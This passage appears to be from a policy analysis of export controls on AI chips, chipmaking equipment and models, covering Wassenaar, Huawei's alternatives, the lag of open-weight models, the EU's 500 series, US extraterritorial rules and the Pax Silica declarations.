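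| Israel | Chip and network design | The Wassenaar dual-use list |
| Singapore | Data centres and trade in chips | A list based on those of the regimes |
| Malaysia | Data centres and chip packaging | A similar list, and since July 2025 a permit for American AI chips that leave the country |
| UAE | Very large data centres, and the Falcon open-weight models | Its own dual-use law, and conditions agreed with the United States |
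| Brazil | Data centres | Mainly nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items |

An entry agreed in Wassenaar would matter more in Singapore than an American rule does. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Singapore enforces the controls of the multilateral regimes but has no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral ones. The same month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. If Wassenaar listed AI chips, Singapore would probably copy the entry, and its customs officers could then stop such a shipment for lack of a permit.

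In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but TSMC had made the die for a different Chinese customer. CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. Taiwan did not add Huawei to its own list of companies that exporters may supply only with a licence until June 2025.

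How much a country's absence from the regimes matters depends on what it supplies. Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Brazil do not make competing AI chips, so their absence mainly makes it harder to stop resale and to find out who is using a data centre. Taiwan could undermine a chip control almost completely, but it has strong reasons to cooperate with the United States and mostly does. China's absence matters most because China can offer buyers an alternative.

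### How good the Chinese alternative is

Total processing performance (TPP) allows a rough comparison. The scores for Huawei's Ascend chips are based on speeds the company has announced. For the 2027 and 2028 chips, those speeds come from a roadmap it published in September 2025. The B300's score is based on its 4-bit speed because TPP uses a chip's highest value.

| Chip | Year | TPP |
|---|---|---|
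| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 60,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | About 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Planned for late 2027 | About 16,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | About 32,000 |

The 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's TPP and about a fifth of the B300's. The chip Huawei plans to release in late 2028 would have about half the TPP of the one Nvidia sold in 2025. The 950 has a lower TPP than the older 910C, but Huawei gave it faster links to other chips, which TPP does not measure.

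Buyers can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei sells a system of 384 of its 910C chips with a combined TPP of about 4.9 million, slightly higher than the 4.3 million of Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s. Analysts estimated that Huawei's system used about four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia rack from the previous generation, but a country that builds power stations quickly can tolerate that.

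The number of chips Huawei can make is a tighter limit. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably grown since. But one American data centre, Colossus 2, has some 550,000 current-generation AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If these are as fast as the B300, the site has about thirteen times the combined TPP of 200,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. A cloud company in São Paulo that cannot get Nvidia's chips would have to compete with Chinese buyers for Huawei's.

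The controls themselves may shrink this gap over time. In a report for a research network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe how Huawei has helped Chinese companies build a chip supply chain that sanctions cannot reach. They warn that the controls may end up making Chinese industry more capable, the opposite of their purpose. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

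It is hard to say how much of China's effort the controls caused, because its government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. A control can slow a rival while strengthening its motive to develop its own chips. Members still control the machines China would need to make better chips, so they have some control over the supply of alternatives as well as the supply of their own chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

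A customer refused access to a closed model can download an open-weight one. How good a substitute it is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which several researchers measured during 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compares them on cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

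| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
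| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, but suppliers in the Arrangement's participating states publish weights too. Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. If the participating states agreed on a control list entry that exempted published models, both models would remain available.

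The lag is longer for hacking than for general ability, and it can hide a wide difference at the hardest tasks. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, they asked it to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

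The testers also gave the models a simulated company network with 32 steps from first access to full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The network had no defenders, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers of the American models would encounter.

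A model that trails the leading ones can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The general figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML test, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train for a public test, knowingly or not, but cannot see the questions in a private one. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. Some of the difference could come from the outside companies that host open models for private tests, since careless hosting can make a model perform worse than it should.

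On any of these figures, the lag is shorter than the time the regime's procedure takes. A Wassenaar proposal takes about twenty months to come into effect in the EU, so an entry written for one model would reach European exporters long after anyone could download an equivalent. A standing entry for all models above some limit would avoid that delay, but equivalents of each new model would still become available within months.

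Epoch AI's data also show that the number of training operations can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed American model from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the limit in the abandoned US entry. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, some 86 times fewer, and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Even if the Grok estimate is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 was still far below a limit of 10²⁶.

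### Why a model control suffers more

The number of customers who can replace a refused Nvidia chip with a Chinese one depends on how many chips Chinese factories make. If Huawei can meet a tenth of the demand, a chip control still restricts most of the rest. A published model, however, can be copied at almost no cost, so one model can serve every refused customer in the world. If Moonshot publishes a good model, a control on equivalent models restricts nobody who is willing to use Moonshot's.

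Buyers have little reason to avoid GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro because of price. In tests that both models always passed, AISI paid about $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was far wider between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28.

A chip control also still has some effect after a model is public, because running a large model takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 of them. A small company can rent that many for an afternoon, but an intelligence service that wants to run thousands of copies day and night needs a data centre.

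A model control could be more useful than this suggests if open models depend partly on closed ones. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, though Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubt it. If the claim is right, restricting access to closed models would make open models lag further behind.

Chinese developers might also stop publishing their models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, is closed, as are that month's American flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). China's proposed export controls could lead other developers to do the same. A lag of a few months still helps people who defend computers, and AISI describes it as time to prepare. But the length of the lag depends largely on companies in China, which is not a member of the Wassenaar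 Arrangement.

### When most buyers are civilian

Critics of AI controls make a broader argument, which applies to chips as well as models. When a technology is in general use, they say, each refused licence costs more and prevents less. A little notation makes it easier to see where one might disagree. Suppose officials refuse a batch of orders, and let

- m be the share of the orders that would have served a military use they want to prevent,
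- s be the chance that such a buyer finds a good substitute,
- B be the harm avoided each time a refusal really does prevent that use, and
- c be the average cost of a refusal to the seller and the customer.

The refusals are worth making if

m × (1 − s) × B > c

For a missile part with m at 50% and s at 20%, the harm avoided must be at least 2.5 times the cost of a refusal. For an AI chip with m at 2% and the same s, it must be at least 62.5 times the cost, or 250 times if a better substitute raises s to 80%. These percentages are invented, but no plausible percentages would make the two cases look alike.

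Export controls can cost suppliers large sums and also hurt their customers. In May 2025 Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for leftover stock and supplies, after its H20 chip became subject to export licensing. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. When the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, companies that used them through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as direct customers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

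Commercial demand for the open alternatives is also growing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. The makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 advertise these models to banks. When reports in July 2026 suggested that the United States might restrict Chinese open models, an association writing for 179 founders and companies asked officials to regulate risky uses and deployments instead of publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others added that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that run open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

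The inequality assumes that officials refuse orders at random, but a licensing office tries to approve hospitals and refuse missile laboratories. If it succeeds, m is much higher among refused orders than in the market, and most civilian buyers face only paperwork and delay. This defence worked reasonably well for encryption in 1999, when the United States refused very few applications. It works less well for AI chips, because a cloud company may not know what its customers will run next year.

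B can also be very large. A government that thinks frontier AI could decide a war will readily accept a ratio of 250.

The deepest disagreement is over m. CNAS lists China's "military–civil fusion strategy", its policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, among the problems that the existing regimes are poorly equipped to address. If any large cluster in China will end up serving the army, m is close to 100% for Chinese buyers, whatever they sell, but if a Chinese shopping platform uses its cluster mostly for shopping, m is a few per cent. Public evidence does not settle which is right. Two members could therefore agree on every number in a chip entry, and one could still approve an order from Shanghai that the other would refuse.

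### A narrow top tier

Supporters of controls reply that members could exempt ordinary AI from licensing and restrict only the most advanced systems, which few suppliers sell and a hospital has no reason to buy. In the notation above, having few suppliers keeps s low, and having few affected orders keeps the total cost low.

Few buyers can afford large clusters, which makes licensing them more practical. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The EU hopes to build four or five of about that size. Officials could know every buyer at this level and spend months on each application, which they could not do for the millions of people who buy graphics cards.

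The reply is strongest for chipmaking machines. The suppliers of the most advanced ones are in member states, only a handful of factories buy them, and Chinese buyers have no equal substitute. Controlling these exports does little harm to the public but considerable harm to the toolmakers, for which China has been a very large market.

This approach suits chips less well. A rule for orders of 100,000 chips would not affect the hospital in Brazil if it bought eight, but could still affect it if it rented eight from a data centre that could not get its 100,000. Smugglers can also split a large order into smaller ones that fall below the threshold. The rule would still cover much less than the current lists, which apply from a single chip.

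Better training methods would also weaken the tier, as they do a limit on training operations. Woodward and Rogoyski say these methods halve the computing needed every eight months. At that rate, a training run that filled a 100,000-chip cluster when a government submitted its proposal would need fewer than 18,000 of the same chips by the time European exporters had to comply. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The reply holds if the purpose is to restrict whoever is furthest ahead, but not if it is to keep a particular ability out of reach for long.

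Of the layers of AI technology, models are the least suited to control by a group of suppliers. Only a few companies have the best models at any moment, and open models catch up within months. Hacking is the most promising exception, because in July 2026 the best closed models had a hacking ability that the open model Kimi K3 lacked entirely. A government could restrict that ability while the gap lasts, if it can act within days.

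### The objection from outside

China objects to the regimes themselves. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that China had proposed on the peaceful use of technology. The resolution noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, and urged states to cooperate on technology for peaceful purposes. Roughly 80 states voted for it and more than 50 against, including the United States and the EU's members. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 applied the same idea to AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote.

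The argument comes from nuclear law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing states complain that a club of suppliers then decided among themselves how much access that right would give in practice. No state has given up military AI in return for chips, so no treaty gives Brazil a right to buy them, though suppliers have no treaty mandate to refuse either. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls, but only for items related to weapons of mass destruction.

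Members of the regimes answer that controls make trade possible, because suppliers would not sell sensitive goods without rules they trust. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes its guidelines this way. Wassenaar's members can also point to their promise not to impede genuine civilian sales. CNAS reported in 2023 that American officials had insisted that the main reason for their controls was national security, not competitiveness.

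That last assurance has become harder to believe. Qiao-Franco and colleagues argue that over the past decade export controls have turned from a non-proliferation tool into a means of keeping economic advantages in great-power competition. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences, though the payment does not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

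China is also inconsistent, because it objects to other countries' export controls while imposing its own. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare-earth processing technologies and other strategic materials, then suspended some of them the following month after talks with the United States. Qiao-Franco and colleagues call China's export control system primarily a tool of deterrence and coercion in economic warfare. Pointing to these controls is a fair answer to China's objections, but not to those of Malaysia or Brazil, which threaten nobody's supply and whose companies now need licences because of what their customers or neighbours might do.

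Their complaint matters in practice because members need these governments to monitor data centres and ports. Some have cooperated in return for access to technology. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China to get chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus. A poorer country has less to offer and may have less reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. One such guarantee would be a promise to approve civilian orders below the top tier in return for controls on resale. Wassenaar's members could recommend this to one another, but each decides its own licences, so a buyer in Malaysia would still need the promise from the United States.

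## Agreements among smaller groups when consensus fails

States that want a control but cannot get it through Wassenaar can adopt it in parallel under their own laws. Such controls are called plurilateral, a term borrowed from trade law, where it describes agreements among some but not all members of a larger body. Casey distinguishes standing groups with restricted membership, such as CoCom, from ad hoc arrangements. For AI, governments have mostly used ad hoc arrangements, beginning with controls on the machines that make the chips.

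### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The American rules of October 2022 stopped US companies from equipping China's most advanced chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could largely carry on selling. In January 2023 officials from the three governments reached an understanding, which they never published. Japan and the Netherlands then each drew up a list of equipment that would need an export licence. Japan's took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and coating silicon. The Dutch list took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition tools, which lay down very thin layers of material, and ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which shine ultraviolet light through a film of water to print finer patterns. The Netherlands already required a licence for machines that use extreme ultraviolet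 light.

The Dutch and Japanese governments wrote their controls much as they would have for Wassenaar, describing the machines covered without naming a target country. A Dutch exporter needs a licence for every destination outside the EU, while Japan offers simpler licences for exports to 42 countries and regions, not including China.

For lithography, the drafters reused a Wassenaar formula that estimates the smallest feature a machine can print:

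smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and K is a constant that the drafters choose. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With the older Wassenaar value of 0.35 for K, their smallest feature comes to 50 nanometres, which is above the limit of 45, so the control does not cover them. With the newer value of 0.25, it comes to about 36 nanometres (ASML advertises 38), and they need a licence. The Dutch entry is also limited to machines that can place one layer of a chip on another with an error of no more than 1.50 nanometres, which excluded the company's older models.

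In October 2023 the United States adopted the same 1.50-nanometre limit. It also claimed authority over foreign machines with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. This covered two ASML models that the Dutch had left out. The claim did not apply if the exporting country itself controlled exports of the machine, and in September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its list. ASML now applies to the Dutch government for those licences rather than to the US government.

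So the three governments matched one another fairly closely on machines, but not on the rest of the American package.

| Part of the US controls | Did the Netherlands and Japan match it in 2023? |
|---|---|
| Licences for listed chipmaking machines | Largely, each for the machines its own companies make |
| Licences for unlisted items going to advanced Chinese chip factories | No |
| Restrictions on citizens who help those factories | No |
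| Licences for AI chips | No |

A Dutch engineer could therefore still service a machine in Shanghai that an American engineer was barred from servicing. The lists also don't show how strictly officials judge licence applications. The United States normally refuses licences for advanced Chinese factories, while the Netherlands decides case by case.

Chinese buyers had months to stock up before the new lists applied. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders for less advanced machines, so the delay probably explains only part of the rise.

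### A licence exception as a reward

In September 2024 BIS gave other governments a reason to match its controls. It introduced licence requirements for quantum computers, some chipmaking and inspection equipment, machines that print metal parts, and the technology for a new type of transistor. The requirements covered exports to nearly every country, but BIS created an exception for countries with equivalent controls. A company in Colorado could ship a quantum computer to Japan without a licence once BIS had recognised Japan's control on quantum computers.

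BIS judges equivalence item by item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for metal printers. Only BIS can veto a country's place on the list. The exception does not cover AI chips, so an ally that copied the American entry for them exactly would have gained nothing under this rule.

The items closely resemble those the EU added a year later. The University of Liège's summary, *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, lists quantum computers, probers for testing chips at very low temperatures, electron microscopes for chip inspection and metal-printing systems among the EU additions. The two sets are so similar that the governments very probably worked from common drafts, most likely the ones their experts had discussed in Vienna.

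### The EU's 500 series

National lists work badly inside the EU because goods move freely between its members. A dealer could buy a listed machine in the Netherlands, take it to a country with no such list and export it from there. EU law offers a partial remedy. Each government notifies the European Commission of its national list, the Commission publishes a compilation, and the other governments may then require authorisation for the same items, but do not have to. VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) reports that the first compilation contained Dutch and Spanish lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the latest, to which Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* counts seven member states with national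 lists for emerging technologies, and these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

The Commission wanted one list for all 27 countries. It can amend the EU list without new legislation, but only to reflect commitments that member states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". For years that meant waiting for the regimes to decide. In its 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed a way to avoid this wait. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) traces the proposal to the wording of this clause, which requires member states to have accepted a commitment but does not expressly require Wassenaar to have adopted it.

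The governments first used this route on 23 May 2025, when they told the Commission that all of them, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent the papers to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 5 June and consulted national experts a week later. It adopted the new list on 8 September. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within two months, and the list became law on 15 November, less than six months after the declaration. The governments made a second declaration on 15 April 2026, and those additions took effect on 20 November, just over seven months later.

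Exporters can recognise the new entries by their numbers. In 4A506, the code for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. The next digit normally identifies the source of the control: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 3 for the Australia Group and 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The new entries have a 5 in this position, which means the control comes from none of these sources.

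#### Wassenaar's text without its vote

The entries follow Wassenaar's format and use the same definitions and general notes as the rest of the list. The EU keeps the most useful product of the Vienna meetings, technical text that officials from many countries have already argued over, but replaces the agreement of 42 governments with that of 27. On both occasions every EU government accepted the commitments, so the EU has removed Russia's veto but apparently still requires unanimity. A government that wanted to protect a toolmaker or a large customer in China could still hold up an entry.

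The member states have also broadened the series. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 additions include shaft-position sensors for machinery, high-voltage power semiconductors, equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, and software libraries for jamming roadside bombs. In the same update, they dropped a control on some quantum computer technology that they had introduced only a year earlier, so they can correct mistakes quickly, whether by adding controls or removing them.

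The United Kingdom replaced its own entries for emerging technologies with 500 series entries that match the EU's, partly to avoid differences between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists*. The new entries took effect on 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Taiwan and others that model their lists on the EU's can also copy these entries. For these countries, the EU list is starting to fill the role that the Wassenaar list used to fill, though they had no say in what the EU governments added.

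#### Legal doubts

The main doubt is whether states can have accepted a commitment "as members" of an arrangement that never adopted it. In the memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), the European Commission argues that its power includes commitments that governments have made as Wassenaar members but that Wassenaar has not yet added to its list. The wording of the clause allows this reading. But the EU's legislators gave the Commission a shortcut for carrying over decisions made elsewhere, and here the member states made the decision themselves. Under the shortcut, Parliament could only accept or reject the whole list, not rewrite entries as it could have under the ordinary procedure.

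Cyprus also poses a difficulty because it belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a Wassenaar member. The Commission may have included the word "also" in its account to cover this case.

The Commission's power originally ran for five years from 9 September 2021, and the law required the Commission to report on it at least nine months before that term ended. It requested a tacit extension of another five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late. The Commission announced the second set of additions on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times, five days after the original term ended. Since the power can renew without a vote, the late report probably doesn't cancel it.

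No court is known to have ruled on any of this. A company that lost a large sale because of a 500 series entry would have a reason to seek a ruling. The first argument is serious enough that the EU would be safer amending the clause to mention commitments made outside a regime's consensus.

### American law abroad

The United States can also regulate foreign companies directly, without going through their governments. Its foreign direct product rule covers items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. The manufacturer needs a licence from BIS to send such an item to a restricted country, company or use, even if neither the item nor the company has ever been in the United States.

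The US foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but its reach became clear in May 2020, when BIS extended it to chips made for Huawei without needing any other government's agreement. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders almost immediately and stopped shipping in mid-September, when a 120-day grace period ended. It complied because its factories depended on American machines, software and service engineers.

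BIS has since also used the rule as a bargaining tool. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS applied a broad version to exports to Russia and exempted countries that imposed similar controls. It first exempted the 27 EU members and five other countries. South Korea was not among them, so its companies might have to ask Washington for licences. It announced matching measures and secured an exemption within about a week. The coalition eventually grew to 39 governments, including Taiwan's, almost as many as Wassenaar has. Its members had a common adversary, as CoCom's did, and most would probably have restricted sales to Russia anyway.

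In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. The new version could cover a foreign machine that contained even one chip made with American technology, which in practice means nearly any modern machine. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt.

Some members of Congress want to take the choice away from BIS. Under the MATCH Act and similar bills, allied governments would have a deadline to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools, and the United States would apply its own rules to companies from countries that missed it. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, share the concern that China could obtain machines critical to its military ambitions, and they want Washington to rally its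 partners. A statutory deadline may rally them, but it also leaves officials less room to accept an ally's nearly equivalent control.

| Method | Time to take effect | Whose agreement it needs | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry, followed by EU law | About 20 months from proposal | 42 governments | Exports from members |
| Dutch and Japanese lists | 9 to 11 months after the US rule | Each government for its own list | Exports from each country |
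| EU 500 series | 6 to 7 months from declaration | 27 governments | Exports from the EU |
| US rule on Huawei's chips | 4 months | The United States alone | Foreign goods made with American technology |

#### The price in consent

The American rule is the fastest of these methods and the only one that can reach a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's help. But it depends on foreign companies still needing American technology, and every use of the rule gives them a reason to buy from someone else. A toolmaker can replace an American component or write its own software, though for the most advanced machines this would take years.

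Other governments also have no duty to enforce an American rule, as Singapore has pointed out. The Dutch route avoids this problem because Dutch customs officers have to stop any machine on the Dutch list.

The resentment can also spread to products that the rule doesn't cover. Saif Khan, the former Biden administration official who criticised the draft chip rules, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". He said this after the United States cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports growing calls for countries to have their own AI.

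China has copied the US practice of requiring licences for some products made abroad. Its rare-earth controls of October 2025, since suspended, would have applied to some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. A Dutch toolmaker could in principle need both a US licence because of a chip in its machine and a Chinese licence because of a magnet.

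For AI models the American rule has done little so far, because BIS never enforced its claim to foreign-trained weights.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States tried a more inviting approach. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, brought partners together in a group called Pax Silica to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as the other founders. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) adds the United Kingdom. The group had 24 signatories by September 2026, including the EU, for which the Commission signed in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

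The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, sees Pax Silica as a change from earlier American policy because it offers members investment and help with buying American AI, instead of only asking them to deny technology to China. India, Singapore and the UAE, which had disliked being in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, all joined. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, attended but did not sign at first.

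Pax Silica's founding text contains one sentence that resembles an export control commitment. In it, the signatories say they understand the importance of coordinating enforcement of "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, as printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Each government keeps its existing policies, so a government without controls on AI chips has none to enforce.

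#### The declaration of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. In the full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories "declare our common understanding" that protecting certain foundations is essential, and affirm that doing so is a "shared endeavor". The declaration contains neither of the commitments reported in the press. Business Today reported that it commits signatories to strengthening safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technologies, and VOA reported that they will work together to stop smuggling.

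| What a working export control needs | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|
| Items with technical limits | A general definition of sensitive technologies |
| A duty to require licences | None |
| A policy on buyers | A reference to unnamed "hostile actors" |
| Reports on refused sales | None |
| A way to add items | Working groups, with no stated power over lists |

The definition covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to the AI supply chain. They count as sensitive if a hostile actor who got them would gain "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage". By including economic leverage, the definition goes well beyond Wassenaar's test, which concerns military capabilities. H100s shipped to a Chinese army laboratory would meet the declaration's definition, and a process for refining rare earths might too. But the declaration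 doesn't require Singapore to make exporters get a licence for either.

The participants repeated the earlier sentence about enforcing their respective policies, but left out the phrase "by countries or entities of concern". The omission may be only editorial, but it made the text slightly easier to sign for governments that trade heavily with China, days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. China's foreign ministry still objected, repeating its opposition to closed and exclusive groupings.

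The State Department proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The last group could conceivably draft a common control-list entry for chips, though the text doesn't require it to.

The declaration's main advantage over Wassenaar is its membership. Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, none of them Wassenaar members, can discuss controls with the United States and Japan without Russia present. Singapore still faced American suspicion after signing, however. Four days later, BIS's new rule singled it out along with four other countries.

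The United States wants a stronger commitment from the wider group. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter warning signatories of a related American statement that they could not also join China's AI framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the letter read. Kazakhstan had joined both. The letter was still a draft in August, and because Pax Silica is non-binding, the United States could respond to a country's refusal only by withholding benefits.

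### Designs for a new body

Some former officials and researchers want something more permanent than ad hoc deals and broader than one country's law. Casey records that Kevin Wolf, who once ran licensing at BIS, told a congressional commission in 2021 that core Wassenaar members could informally "get alignment on new types of items". The Dutch and Japanese lists came fairly close to that. More ambitious proposals would create a new group, adopt a treaty or move the list to another body.

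#### A CoCom for chips

A group modelled on CoCom would bring together the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. These are the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, perhaps with Germany, whose companies make the mirrors and lasers in ASML's best machines. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and a new group could admit it on the same basis.

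Six governments could still decide by consensus, since none is an adversary of the others, but they would disagree about money. South Korean companies run large memory-chip factories in China, and ASML earns a good part of its income there. A strict rule would cost these suppliers far more than the others, so the group might need to compensate them. CoCom was part of a larger American strategy that included foreign aid and freer trade, whereas since 2025 the United States has imposed tariffs on goods from most of the countries it would be inviting.

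Each member would still enforce the controls itself, but the members could exchange buyers' names and intelligence that they would never circulate at Wassenaar. They could also revive CoCom's veto over individual sales. This is practical for lithography machines, because ASML sells a few hundred a year and only a small number of factories buy the advanced ones. A veto over every AI chip sale would be impractical, because even a hospital that wanted eight chips would have to wait for six governments to read its application. The group would therefore need to limit the veto to very large clusters.

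#### A chip non-proliferation treaty

A treaty could copy the nuclear bargain. States without large AI clusters would accept inspection of their data centres in return for the right to buy chips for peaceful use. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, outlines a related idea. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that joined, and keep outsiders from undercutting the rules.

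In theory, this design is the best for civilian buyers, because it would oblige suppliers to provide access that they now grant as a favour. It would also address the complaint of countries such as Brazil and give inspectors a legal right of entry.

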